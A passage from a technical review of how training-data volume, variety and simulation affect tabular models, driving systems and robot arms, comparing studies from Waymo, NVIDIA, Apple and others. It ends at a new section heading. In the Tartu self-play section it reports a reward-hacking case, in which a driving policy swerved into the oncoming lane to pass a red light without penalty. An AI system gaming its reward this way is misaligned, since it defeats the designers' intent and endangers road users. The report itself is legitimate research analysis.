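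In the main experiments, these models received only rows from the training period, so their results show the effect of data volume more clearly. One of them, TabPFN v3.5, did better with 640,000 rows than with 10,000 on all eight OOD tests. Others were less consistent. For the medium version of a model named Kumo, average precision on flight delays rose from 0.358 at 10,000 rows to 0.363 at 80,000, then fell to 0.351 at 640,000.

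Rubachev and colleagues then made the shift stronger in three tasks by restricting the period that supplied the training rows:

- For Weather, they kept the latest 10% of training rows, from late spring 2023, and tested on July.
- For Flight Delay, they kept only March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and tested on 2024.
- For Cooking Time, they kept the earliest 25% of training rows and tested on the end of December 2023.

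They added between 5,000 and 40,000 target-like rows to TabPFN's context. This helped a great deal when there were few training rows, and larger additions helped more. But as the number of training rows grew, OOD performance began to fall on all three tasks. One likely reason is dilution, since 40,000 target-like rows make up 80% of the context beside 10,000 old rows but only 6% beside 640,000. The model has no instruction to treat the target-like rows as a better guide to the test period.

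A multilayer perceptron that used the target-like rows only for selection was generally more stable and even improved as old rows were added. It gained little from having 40,000 target-like rows instead of 5,000. The comparison shows that including target-like rows in the input is not always enough to prevent a decline. It does not establish that selection is generally a better use of those rows, because both the model and the role of the data changed.

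Rubachev and colleagues describe their work as a controlled study, not a benchmark, and consider eight datasets the minimum for such a study. They kept the validation sets the same size throughout, but a team with 10,000 training rows would rarely have another 50,000 for validation. They also do not directly rank foundation models against the other models, because foundation models currently handle up to about a million rows and nobody has settled how they should use validation data. In the time-based tasks, the validation period comes shortly before the test period, and validation would probably help less if conditions changed abruptly between the two.

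### Adding older years

Teams often get more rows by adding older data, which changes the training distribution as well as the volume. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When the Past Misleads*, using simulated data in which they controlled the shift. Without shift, longer histories improved performance, but the gains soon levelled off. Covariate shift alone made no significant difference. Under concept shift, longer histories could worsen performance.

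In their simulation of concept shift, the coefficients that link inputs to outcomes move in a straight line from year to year. A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose one coefficient changes by $d$ each year, and a model trained on the last $k$ years learns its average over them. That average is out of date by $(k+1)/2$ years when the model predicts the next year. If one year of data gives an estimate with variance $v$, the expected squared error of the coefficient is

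$$\left(\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2d^2+\frac{v}{k}.$$

With $v=20d^2$, the error is $21d^2$ for one year of data, $10.7d^2$ for three years and $43.9d^2$ for twelve. Three years is the best choice, and twelve is worse than one. If each year had ten times as many rows, $v$ would be $2d^2$ and the latest year alone would be best. Large volumes of recent data therefore make old data less useful.

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) gives a general result for estimating an average that can drift by up to $\Delta$ per period. The best window of recent periods to use has a length proportional to $\Delta^{-2/3}$, and the resulting error is proportional to $\Delta^{1/3}$. If drift is eight times as large, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles. A longer archive doesn't lower that error, because the extra periods fall outside the best window.

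Yao and colleagues also used 12 years of student records from 23 US community colleges to predict which students would stay enrolled. Performance declined as they added older years, and concept shift was a key contributor. They estimated concept shift by comparing outcomes among students with similar records in the old and new data, then subtracting the part of the difference that covariate shift could explain, so the attribution depends on how well that subtraction works. The predictions also became less fair when the data for marginalised groups had shifted differently from the data for their peers.

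A shorter window leaves fewer rows to learn from. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025), a study of investment return forecasts, finds that neither more data nor a more complex model always helps when the market changes over time. Severe change calls for a short window, which may leave a flexible model with too few examples to benefit from its flexibility.

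## Scaling experiments on driving logs and robot demonstrations

A model that drives a car or moves a robot arm affects its own later inputs, so researchers test it in both open loop and closed loop. Waymo and NVIDIA both published scaling studies of driving in 2025, but their results differ on whether open-loop and closed-loop scores improve together.

### Waymo's half a million hours

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on recordings of Waymo's human safety drivers, leaving out all autonomous miles. The paper's summary gives the total as about 500,000 hours, but its table of statistics lists 447,000. The models receive the output of Waymo's perception system rather than camera images. This output lists the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the lines of the road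 and the state of the traffic lights. From five seconds of this data, a model predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. It builds each path from a fixed list of small movements, much as a language model builds a sentence from a fixed list of tokens.

The researchers trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. At each of seven computing budgets, they looked for the best balance between a larger model and more training examples. If $C$ is the amount of computation, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of examples, the best choices were

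$$N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.63},\qquad D_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.44}.$$

With ten times the computation, the best driving model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computation, it is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it processes far more examples for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to process a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

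Prediction error fell along a power law towards a floor as computation grew. These curves don't isolate the value of collecting more driving data, because the researchers varied the number of examples by training for more or fewer steps on a single collection. They think the floor may partly reflect the collection's limited size and the overlap between its examples.

To get a closed-loop score, they briefly retrained each model to plan for the Waymo car alone along a given route, then let it drive for 30 seconds in a simulator. Some of the other road users replayed recorded movements, while learned models that could react controlled the rest. Ten times a second, the simulation went through the same steps:

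1. The model generated 128 possible paths.
2. A fixed rule picked a path close to most of the others, with a bonus for progress along the route.
3. The car followed that path for a tenth of a second.

A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The researchers adjusted the progress bonus so that every model was about equally assertive. Failures fell roughly as a power law as computation grew, so open-loop and closed-loop performance improved together. The researchers caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish that the closed-loop trend is a power law.

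This is good evidence that scale helps a model that acts, but it is hard to tell how much safer the larger models were. The failure count combines collisions with runs in which the car was merely faster or slower than the human, so it could fall without any drop in collisions. Thirty seconds also leaves little time for small errors to build up. And the study reports no test in a city missing from the training data.

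A smaller experiment tested whether a model can learn to drive by watching other people's cars. Models trained only on the movements of other road users also predicted the Waymo car's movements reasonably well, and ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two or three miles of the Waymo driver's own driving. Learning from other vehicles would make data much cheaper to collect, although Waymo's cars recorded all of the vehicles in this experiment, on the same streets.

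### NVIDIA's test in new places

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, varied the amount of recorded driving from 16 to 8,192 hours across ten datasets, each containing the previous one and twice its size. Their model is end-to-end, meaning that one network turns camera images into a planned path. It also receives the car's speed and acceleration and an instruction such as "turn", and it plans three seconds ahead.

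The recordings come from more than ten countries, and the test locations are separate from the training locations. The researchers kept the proportions of road types, daylight, and wet or snowy roads similar across all the datasets. The test therefore measures how well the models handle new places, but not new conditions.

The main open-loop score is the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds. For the smaller of two models, the last doubling of data, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, reduced this error by 2.6%, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. On turns, it reduced the error by 3.5%.

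For the closed-loop score, Naumann and colleagues ran their models on two simulated highway routes with little traffic and measured the average distance before the car left the drivable area. This distance grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre, or one departure every 36 seconds at 100 km/h. According to their fitted curve, the open-loop error fell by another 16% between 256 and 8,192 hours, but the cars did not stay on the road any longer. A larger planning component did not help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's.

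Naumann and colleagues blame this partly on compounding error. They suggest adding examples of recovery or training the model in closed loop.

Baniodeh and colleagues knew of earlier studies in which open-loop and closed-loop scores disagreed. They argued that those studies had compared models of different designs, whereas their own changed only the scale. That cannot explain NVIDIA's plateau, because Naumann and colleagues also kept the design fixed as they added data. Other differences between the two experiments might:

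- NVIDIA's models learned from real camera images and then had to interpret simulated ones. Waymo's models received a description of the scene, so they avoided this problem.
- NVIDIA's models saw a single moment, while Waymo's saw five seconds of movement.
- Waymo's best models grew along with the amount of training, while NVIDIA compared only two network sizes as the data grew.
- NVIDIA used only two routes, so one difficult stretch of road could have produced the plateau.

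The NVIDIA result shows that better open-loop performance doesn't always lead to better driving, but two routes are too few to show that it usually doesn't.

The open-loop score, which measures distance from the human's recorded path, can reward the worse plan, as KE:SAI, a research group that develops open driving models, explains in *Making Progress Measurable* (2026). Suppose the human drove at 20 metres per second. A plan that stays in the lane at 16 metres per second is on average 6 metres from the human's position over three seconds. A plan that matches the human's speed but drifts steadily off the road, ending 4 metres to the side, is on average only 2 metres away and gets the better score.

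### The cost of another 5%

NVIDIA's fit shows how much more driving a given open-loop gain would take. With $x$ as hours of training data and $y$ as the error relative to that of the 16-hour model, Naumann and colleagues found

$$y = 0.543+1.358\,x^{-0.396}.$$

At 8,192 hours, $y$ is 0.581. An error 1% lower would be 0.5755, which requires

$$x=\left(\frac{0.5755-0.543}{1.358}\right)^{-1/0.396}\approx 12{,}400\ \text{hours},$$

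or about 4,200 more than they had. Their own figures are about 4,000 additional hours for a 1% improvement, 29,000 for 3% and 273,000 for 5%. The last of these would make the dataset about 34 times its present size. The cost rises so steeply because of the floor of 0.543. Even unlimited data would lower the error by only 6.6%.

These forecasts are probably somewhat optimistic. When fitted to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours, the curve predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

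However, the floor is specific to this model. A network with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million reached the same error with only about 3,000 hours of driving. Once the smaller network had reached its floor, a developer would have gained far more from enlarging it than from recording more driving, though the larger network would presumably reach a floor too.

### Robot arms in new rooms

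*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) separates the effect of data variety from that of data volume more cleanly than either driving study. Researchers from Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, trained policies by behaviour cloning, and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

They started with two tasks. In one, the robot pours water from a bottle into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. For each task they recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in every environment. They then trained policies on subsets of these recordings, varying the number of environments and the number of demonstrations per environment separately.

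The researchers tested each policy in eight environments that were not in its training data, with new objects. A tester scored every step of the task. To reduce bias, they evaluated several policies in the same session, picked one at random for each trial, and used the same starting positions for all of them.

Policies kept improving as the number of environments and objects grew, and their shortfall from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law. Extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. With 32 environments, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per environment. In another experiment, with 16 environments and four objects in each, 800 demonstrations did about as well as 6,400.

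New environments were harder to handle than new objects. With only eight training objects, policies already scored above 0.8 out of 1 on unseen objects in a familiar room. Once the training data covered 16 environments, adding more objects to each made almost no difference. The researchers therefore recommend collecting data in as many environments as possible, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. They applied this to two further tasks, for which four people collected all the data in one afternoon.

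| Task | Success in unseen environments | Standard deviation between environments |
|---|---|---|
| Pour water | 85.0% | 19.4 points |
| Place mouse | 92.5% | 9.7 points |
| Fold towel | 87.5% | 17.1 points |
| Unplug charger | 90.0% | 14.1 points |

These are impressive results for so little data, but they come from four fairly simple tasks with a separate policy for each. Performance also varied widely between rooms, so a robot that pours water successfully 85% of the time overall may do much worse in a particular kitchen. Higher reliability would take many more environments and objects. For the mouse task, the fitted power law predicts that a score of 0.99 needs 1,191 environments, each with its own object, or 37 times as many as the researchers used. With only six data points, they did not try to fit a floor like the one in NVIDIA's curve, so this estimate may be too low.

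A small set of varied demonstrations was enough only in combination with large-scale pre-training on other data. Each policy used a pre-trained vision network, which the researchers fine-tuned on their demonstrations. The score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03 when they trained the same network from scratch, and to zero when they used the pre-trained network without fine-tuning it.

They also found that open-loop error on held-out recordings often did not correlate with performance on the real robot. This agrees with NVIDIA's result, and here the closed-loop tests were run on a physical robot.

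### Models for many robots and tasks

Other researchers want a single model that can control different robots and do many tasks. The largest dataset for this in 2024, Open X-Embodiment, had more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot in many laboratories. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* noted that models trained on it still needed more data from each new environment. The single-task policies, by contrast, could work in a new room after training on a few thousand recordings from 32 places.

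Some more recent evidence is favourable. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, reported in 2025 that his team had trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, an ability that programmers previously had to build in by hand. If this result holds, varied demonstrations can supply some of the corrective examples that recordings of perfect performance lack. But MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, which describes the work, gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how reliable the recoveries were.

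### A driving model trained in a day

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) at first seems a strong counterexample to the case for large datasets. It presents a driving model with 68 million parameters that uses only a front camera and trains in under a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. KE:SAI reports that the model does better than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source closed-loop simulator. Alpamayo 1 has about 10 billion parameters and, according to KE:SAI, trained on 80,000 hours of proprietary driving data.

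KE:SAI used about 1,800 hours, some 44 times less. About 1,650 came from a public NVIDIA dataset, 124 from nuPlan, another public dataset, and 7 from AlpaSim's training scenes. NVIDIA says that its public dataset contains some of the data it used to train and evaluate Alpamayo 1. The two models therefore learned partly from the same recordings.

The test favours KE:SAI in one respect. NVIDIA reconstructed AlpaSim's first roughly 900 scenes from the same public dataset, which makes up more than 90% of KE:SAI's training data but at most about 2% of Alpamayo 1's. The image experiments showed that adding data from other sources can dilute the data that best match a test. KE:SAI's advantage would be small if the rest of NVIDIA's recordings are similar to the public ones, but outsiders cannot check because most of the recordings are not public.

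The two models also differ in more than their data. Alpamayo 1 produces written reasoning along with its planned path, and NVIDIA offers it partly as a teacher for smaller models. KE:SAI built its model for driving alone and designed the training to prevent two shortcuts. One is the copycat problem, in which a model simply keeps its current speed. The other is steering towards the route points that tell the car where to go, even when a point lies off the road. Training has three stages:

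1. The network learns to recognise the road and other road users, without being told the car's speed or route.
2. It learns to plan a path using the car's speed, still without route points.
3. It learns to follow up to three route points, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. Training hides each point 91% of the time, so about 75% of the examples have none ($0.91^3\approx0.75$).

KE:SAI found that, with the same amount of computation, this worked better than giving the planner route points from the start. That is better evidence for engineered training than the comparison with Alpamayo, in which the data, network size and training method all changed at once.

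There are also reasons to wait for independent results. KE:SAI helps run the AlpaSim challenge, which, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, measures how long a model drives without causing an incident. NVIDIA, KE:SAI and HKU's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) says that in October the organisers corrected a scoring error that had counted some acceptable driving as failure, and rescored existing entries. They also extended a deadline after concerns about the timing of KE:SAI's release, which gave competitors a strong new baseline late in the contest. Neither event shows that KE:SAI's result is wrong, and anyone can check it because KE:SAI released its code and trained models.

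The headline comparison also leaves out Alpamayo 2 Super, a newer NVIDIA model with 34 billion parameters and additional training by reinforcement learning. NVIDIA reports that it scored 1.50 on AlpaSim, with a margin of 0.13, across 913 scenes. KE:SAI's claim to match the best published models on six benchmarks similarly covers only models trained purely by imitating human drivers, without closed-loop training or tuning for a particular benchmark.

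The comparison shows that a small model trained on 1,800 well-matched hours can beat a much larger one in this simulator. To find out how much the other 78,000 hours would help, someone would have to train KE:SAI's model on all 80,000.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots have far less training data than language models. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest collection of demonstrations in which people steer robots by remote control holds about one year of data, which many people and robots working in parallel gathered in less than a year. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as the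 vision-language model's would take around 100,000 years.

The first figure is about right as a reading time. Baniodeh and colleagues put the training text of Meta's language model Llama 3 at 14 trillion tokens. Reading it without a break would take about 80,000 years, at 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token.

The waiting time is much less secure, for several reasons:

- It assumes a constant rate of collection. If the amount collected each year doubled annually, the total would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years.
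- It covers only remote-controlled demonstrations. Waymo's 447,000 hours come to 51 years of driving, and Goldberg himself reports 22 years of data from working warehouse robots, though each of these collections covers a narrow kind of task.
- It assumes that a robot must learn everything from robot data. The policies that poured water and folded towels got much of what they needed from a vision network trained on ordinary images.
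- It measures data in time, which ignores coverage. A hundred thousand years of folding towels in one laboratory would not produce a general-purpose robot.

The manipulation study suggests a much lower figure than Goldberg's. Four people collected the data for two tasks in an afternoon. At that rate, data for a thousand tasks would take 2,000 person-afternoons, or about a year for eight people. But this assumes that the other tasks are just as simple, that one failure in ten is acceptable, and that people can tell the robot which policy to use. The estimate is probably too optimistic, by about as much as Goldberg's is too pessimistic.

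Goldberg considers two other sources of data and finds both inadequate for teaching robots to handle objects. Simulators work well for robots that walk or fly, he says, but don't model contact and friction reliably. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but researchers cannot yet recover precise finger and object movements from it.

### Engineered components and the reply

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are fully general and letting them collect data on the job. To make them reliable enough for customers, he would combine learned models with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. This includes filters that estimate an object's position from noisy sensor readings, planners that compute a collision-free path from geometry, and controllers that correct small deviations. Engineers can test and replace each part separately. The data the robots collect then improve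 their performance and help them learn related skills, which makes them useful in more places.

Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Its machines have sorted over 100 million parcels in four years, or roughly 500 for each hour of recorded robot time. Goldberg says they drop a parcel a few times an hour, so their failure rate is probably below 1%, and human operators deal with the dropped parcels. The machines are much more reliable than the manipulation policies, which succeeded 85% to 92.5% of the time, though Ambi's machines do one task in a familiar setting. Goldberg does not compare them with purely learned ones. His other example is Waymo, but he has only been told that it uses the same approach as Ambi.

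In May 2025, he moderated a public debate in Atlanta on whether data will solve robotics. Tedrake and Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), argued that it will. According to CSAIL's own account of the event, Rus said that physics gives clean models for controlled environments but that their assumptions fail outside them. Nobody can write equations that cover folding laundry or working safely beside a person, so robots have to learn such tasks from experience. Her team records people cooking, with sensors for eye gaze, fingertip pressure and muscle movement. The case for data also included Tedrake's apple-slicing robot, an example of data replacing a component that people used to program.

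Leslie Kaelbling, also at MIT, took the other side with Aude Billard and Frank Park. Kaelbling warned that systems without models can work for a while and then suddenly fail. Billard said that robot data are scarce while the variations in physical tasks are endless, so scaling data without underlying structure would produce brittle systems. Animesh Garg argued for combining the two approaches, citing robots that were trained on raw data and struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could predict.

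The two sides disagree less than the motion suggests. Goldberg accepts Sutton's argument that learned systems will eventually overtake engineered ones, but doubts that the public and investors will wait. Tedrake said that robotics will probably need both data and models, and that it is still unsettled which should lead. Rus wants variety as well as volume, with data from many kinds of robots, homes, hospitals and factories, which fits the results of the manipulation experiments.

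The scaling studies can't show how much engineering a robot needs, because both driving systems included engineered parts. Waymo's models relied on a separate perception system and a hand-written rule for choosing between paths, and NVIDIA's system used a rule-based controller to turn planned paths into steering and braking. Researchers would have to remove those parts at several dataset sizes to see whether they matter less as the data grow.

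## Experiments that train driving systems in simulation

Recorded driving contains few examples of a car recovering from its own mistakes, and Naumann and colleagues partly blamed this shortage for the plateau in their closed-loop results. A simulator can generate as many of these examples as a developer has the computing power to run, since a simulated car can drift, skid and crash without hurting anyone. Several teams have trained driving policies this way without human driving examples, but nearly all the evidence that these policies drive well comes from other simulators.

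### Kinds of simulator

Simulators differ mainly in how they control the other road users and in what they show the learning car.

- A log-replay simulator moves the other road users along their recorded paths. Their behaviour is realistic but they cannot react, so if the learning car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind may drive straight into it.
- A simulator with reactive traffic lets the other cars respond. Many use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car in front. Others use learned policies. In self-play, the other cars run copies of the policy in training, so the traffic changes as the policy improves.
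- A reconstructed scene adds camera images. Software builds a three-dimensional model of a real street from recordings, then renders the view from positions that the recording car never occupied.
- A generated world comes from a model trained on video, which can produce scenes that nobody has filmed.

The fastest simulators represent the world as a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds, and produce no images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a compromise called Gigapixel, which draws road users as plain boxes. It produces images about 1,000 times faster than HUGSIM, a simulator made from reconstructed scenes. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to give up some realism to train on more simulated driving.

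### One round of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to earn more of it. Nobody has to record the right action. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies this way on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy one. A round of their training goes roughly as follows:

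1. The simulator picks an area 200 metres square, places 32 vehicles in it, and gives each a series of waypoints about five seconds' drive apart. It also adds stationary vehicles and pedestrians.
2. Ten times a second, each vehicle receives the positions and speeds of nearby objects, the layout of the road and the state of the traffic lights. The policy assigns a probability to each available steering angle and acceleration, and the simulator draws one of each.
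3. The simulator moves everything forward by a tenth of a second and calculates each vehicle's reward. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25. Hitting another vehicle at $v$ metres per second costs $C(1+0.1v)$, so a collision at 10 metres per second costs 2 when $C=1$, as much as eight waypoints earn.
4. The training program compares the rewards that followed each action with the prediction of a second network, the critic. It makes actions that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the policy can change at once.
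5. The updated policy drives in the next round.

The simulator draws the collision weight $C$ at random between 0 and 1 for each vehicle, along with similar weights for leaving the road and crossing red lights. Some vehicles therefore prioritize avoiding collisions over almost everything else, while others do little to avoid them, and the policy must learn to drive among both. Like DAgger, this method trains the policy on situations that its own actions create, but it replaces the expert's labels with a reward. The quality of the trained policy therefore depends on how well the reward describes good driving.

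### Gigaflow

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used this approach at a far larger scale than earlier work. In Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple, a single network with six million parameters controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Waymo's recordings cover 51 years. At the reported price of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000.

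The roads are much less varied than that distance suggests. Gigaflow uses eight synthetic maps with a total of 136 kilometres of road, and randomly stretches, shears and mirrors them. Most of the variety comes from the traffic. Each simulated world has up to 150 vehicles, each with a different driving style.

Much of the experience was also uninformative. Cars spent most of their time in ordinary traffic, where the critic already predicted the outcome well, so the training program discarded up to 80% of the samples. But some skills needed the full volume of experience. In a test where road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without lights, the policy became reliable only after about 1.6 billion kilometres. Gigaflow is therefore evidence that very large amounts of data help, as long as the policy generates the data by acting.

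Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it on data from any of them. It beat the best previous system on each, including systems designed for that benchmark. On nuPlan with reactive traffic it scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.1 for a strong rule-based planner. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the researchers judged only five of those collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. They were assessing their own system, but they published videos of all the reported infractions.

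However, all three benchmarks are simulated. nuPlan and Waymax start from recorded scenes, but the other vehicles then follow versions of IDM, and each scenario lasts only 8 to 14 seconds. *CaRL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for driving, therefore calls the result "Sim2Sim transfer". Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also say that they worked entirely in simulation and that claims about physical driving would need further techniques and tests.

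In simulation, the trained policy drove over 3 million kilometres between incidents, whereas American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison with human driving is not fair, because every vehicle in that test ran the same policy with settings that put safety first, so each car could rely on the others to behave as it would.

*CaRL* also suggests that the benchmarks may not require so much driving. Its best model scored 93.1 on the same nuPlan test after training on a thousandth as many samples. The total computation was similar, because Gigaflow simulates each sample much faster.

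### What broke in the Tartu policies

Sisask and colleagues followed Gigaflow's general approach but did not match its results. They trained a Deep Sets network, which has a similar design to Gigaflow's, and a Transformer, the design behind most language models. All scores below are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | 93 | 30 | 29 |
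| LAV (CARLA routes) | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| Longest6 (CARLA routes) | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

Scale may explain part of the gap. The Tartu networks had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. The Deep Sets network trained on 630 years of driving and the Transformer on 57 years. But Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of the failures and found causes that training on more driving might not remove.

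One failure was reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and a vehicle loses reward if it crosses the line. The Transformer policy sometimes used the oncoming lane to drive around the line and through the red light without losing reward. This accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. In most of the others, the vehicle had crossed the line before the light turned red, which is a violation in CARLA but did not reduce the reward in training.

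More training is unlikely to stop this behaviour while it increases the reward, so the researchers suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red. But they were puzzled that Gigaflow committed very few such violations with what they believed was a very similar reward. Some other difference between the systems must also matter.

The policies also ignored stop signs, again partly because of the reward. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs, so the researchers gave no reward for stopping. In CARLA, the Transformer policy stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. In 14% of the 117 violations the researchers watched, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

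Reliance on other drivers is harder to correct. In 63 test scenarios, one car approached a junction on the main road and another on a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of scenarios. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed who gave way in only one scenario. When both cars run the same policy, they can settle on any convention that avoids a crash, but a human driver on the main road would expect to go first.

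*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this as a general problem with self-play: a policy that maximises reward may be unpredictable to people and fail to coordinate with them safely. It addresses this by rewarding the policy for resembling a model trained on human driving. Recordings of human driving therefore still seem useful for teaching conventions, even when a policy can learn to control the car without them.

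The Tartu experiments also show that a policy can depend on details of its simulator. In early tests, vehicles took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the researchers limited the friction of the tyres. They also randomly varied friction and the strength of the steering and acceleration. This technique, domain randomisation, varies a simulator's appearance or physics so that a policy can handle differences in other environments. Without the variation in steering and acceleration, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator that models vehicles differently. If a policy can fail when moved between simulators, it may well fail in a real car.

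### Do the other cars need to learn too?

*DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, suggests that reinforcement learning can work well with only one learning car. Its training simulations start from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes, and the other vehicles either replay their recorded paths or follow rules. The policy scored 94.3 on the nuPlan test where Gigaflow scored 93.8. In a version of that test where other road users replay their recorded paths, the policy scored 95.2, while repeating the human driver's path scored 93.5.

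The team also tried self-play by letting the policy control some of the other vehicles. It reports that the benefit on nuPlan was small, and attributes this to the benchmark's cars following IDM, which means a policy gains little from learning to interact with more natural drivers. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that nuPlan can't show whether self-play would help among people. The team chose self-play for the version it put on real roads.

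*DriveZero* takes its starting scenes and goals from recordings of human driving, and only the driving behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. The camera-based version also uses a vision network trained on a mixture of driving images and large web collections. *DriveZero* therefore learns control through simulated practice and perception from large passive datasets.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning in one simulator

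The idea that imitation learning needs to be combined with reinforcement learning predates these systems. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), by Waymo researchers, combined the two on recorded driving to make a policy more robust in difficult situations. More recent studies compare training methods in the same simulator, which makes it easier to see what each contributes.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained policies on increasing numbers of scenes from Waymo's public dataset and tested them on unseen scenes. The imitation policy improved at first but levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. The reinforcement-learning policy, trained on at most 10,000 scenes, collided and left the road far less often, and it covered 99% of the distance to its goal.

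Reinforcement learning used more experience than the number of scenes suggests, because the policy could drive through each scene many times and see a different outcome each time. The imitation policies also received five moments of history as input, while the reinforcement-learning policies received one. Jeon and colleagues had to exclude scenes with traffic lights and overpasses, which left about 90,000 of more than 400,000 scenes. The plateau in their results is good evidence that extra recordings brought diminishing returns in this set-up, but not that 20,000 scenes would be enough for city driving.

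The researchers also used a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the future positions of other vehicles from each network's internal values. More data helped the networks disregard distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they still registered the dangerous ones too late. The networks also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier. This suggests that the networks partly relied on those vehicles as spurious features.

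Rowe and colleagues made a closer comparison by training the same camera-based network in Gigapixel in three ways: behaviour cloning, DAgger with a single learning car, and DAgger in self-play, where the network controlled every vehicle. In both DAgger versions, a small policy already trained by reinforcement learning acted as the expert and labelled the states that the learner reached. Behaviour cloning levelled off at about 100 million steps, while self-play continued to improve.

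The researchers then adapted the networks to real camera images and tested them in HUGSIM. The scores below, out of 100, combine safety, comfort and progress.

| Training method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 45.2 | 22.7 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 18.6 |
| DAgger, one learning car | 61.8 | 32.0 | 15.1 | 24.3 | 30.1 |
| DAgger in self-play | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |

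Training one car on the states it reached itself accounted for 11.5 of the 14.6 points between behaviour cloning and self-play. Letting every car learn added only 3.1, consistent with the small benefit in *DriveZero*. Most of self-play's advantage therefore seems to come from practice with feedback.

A more advanced version of the network averaged 38.5 after self-play, against 35.7 after learning from human recordings. Both averages are low in absolute terms, so neither network was close to reliable. In the Extreme tier, the imitation version scored higher, with 32.5 against 21.6. Rowe and colleagues found that it drove fast enough to escape cars that were trying to hit it, whereas the self-play version yielded and often got stuck. But the imitation version was also moving faster when it collided, at an average of 5.3 metres per second, compared with 2.0 for the self-play version.

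Replacing human examples with those of a reinforcement-learning policy does not always help. *DriveZero* trained the same camera-based planner on different target paths for the same recorded scenes. On a test of real scenes, the planner scored 93.9 when trained on human paths and 93.6 when trained on paths from the paper's reinforcement-learning policy. The score rose to 94.4 only when the team also had the policy drive to different destinations from the same starting points. A recording contains only the route the human took, so this variety is difficult to obtain without simulation.

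### Adding simulated scenes to recordings

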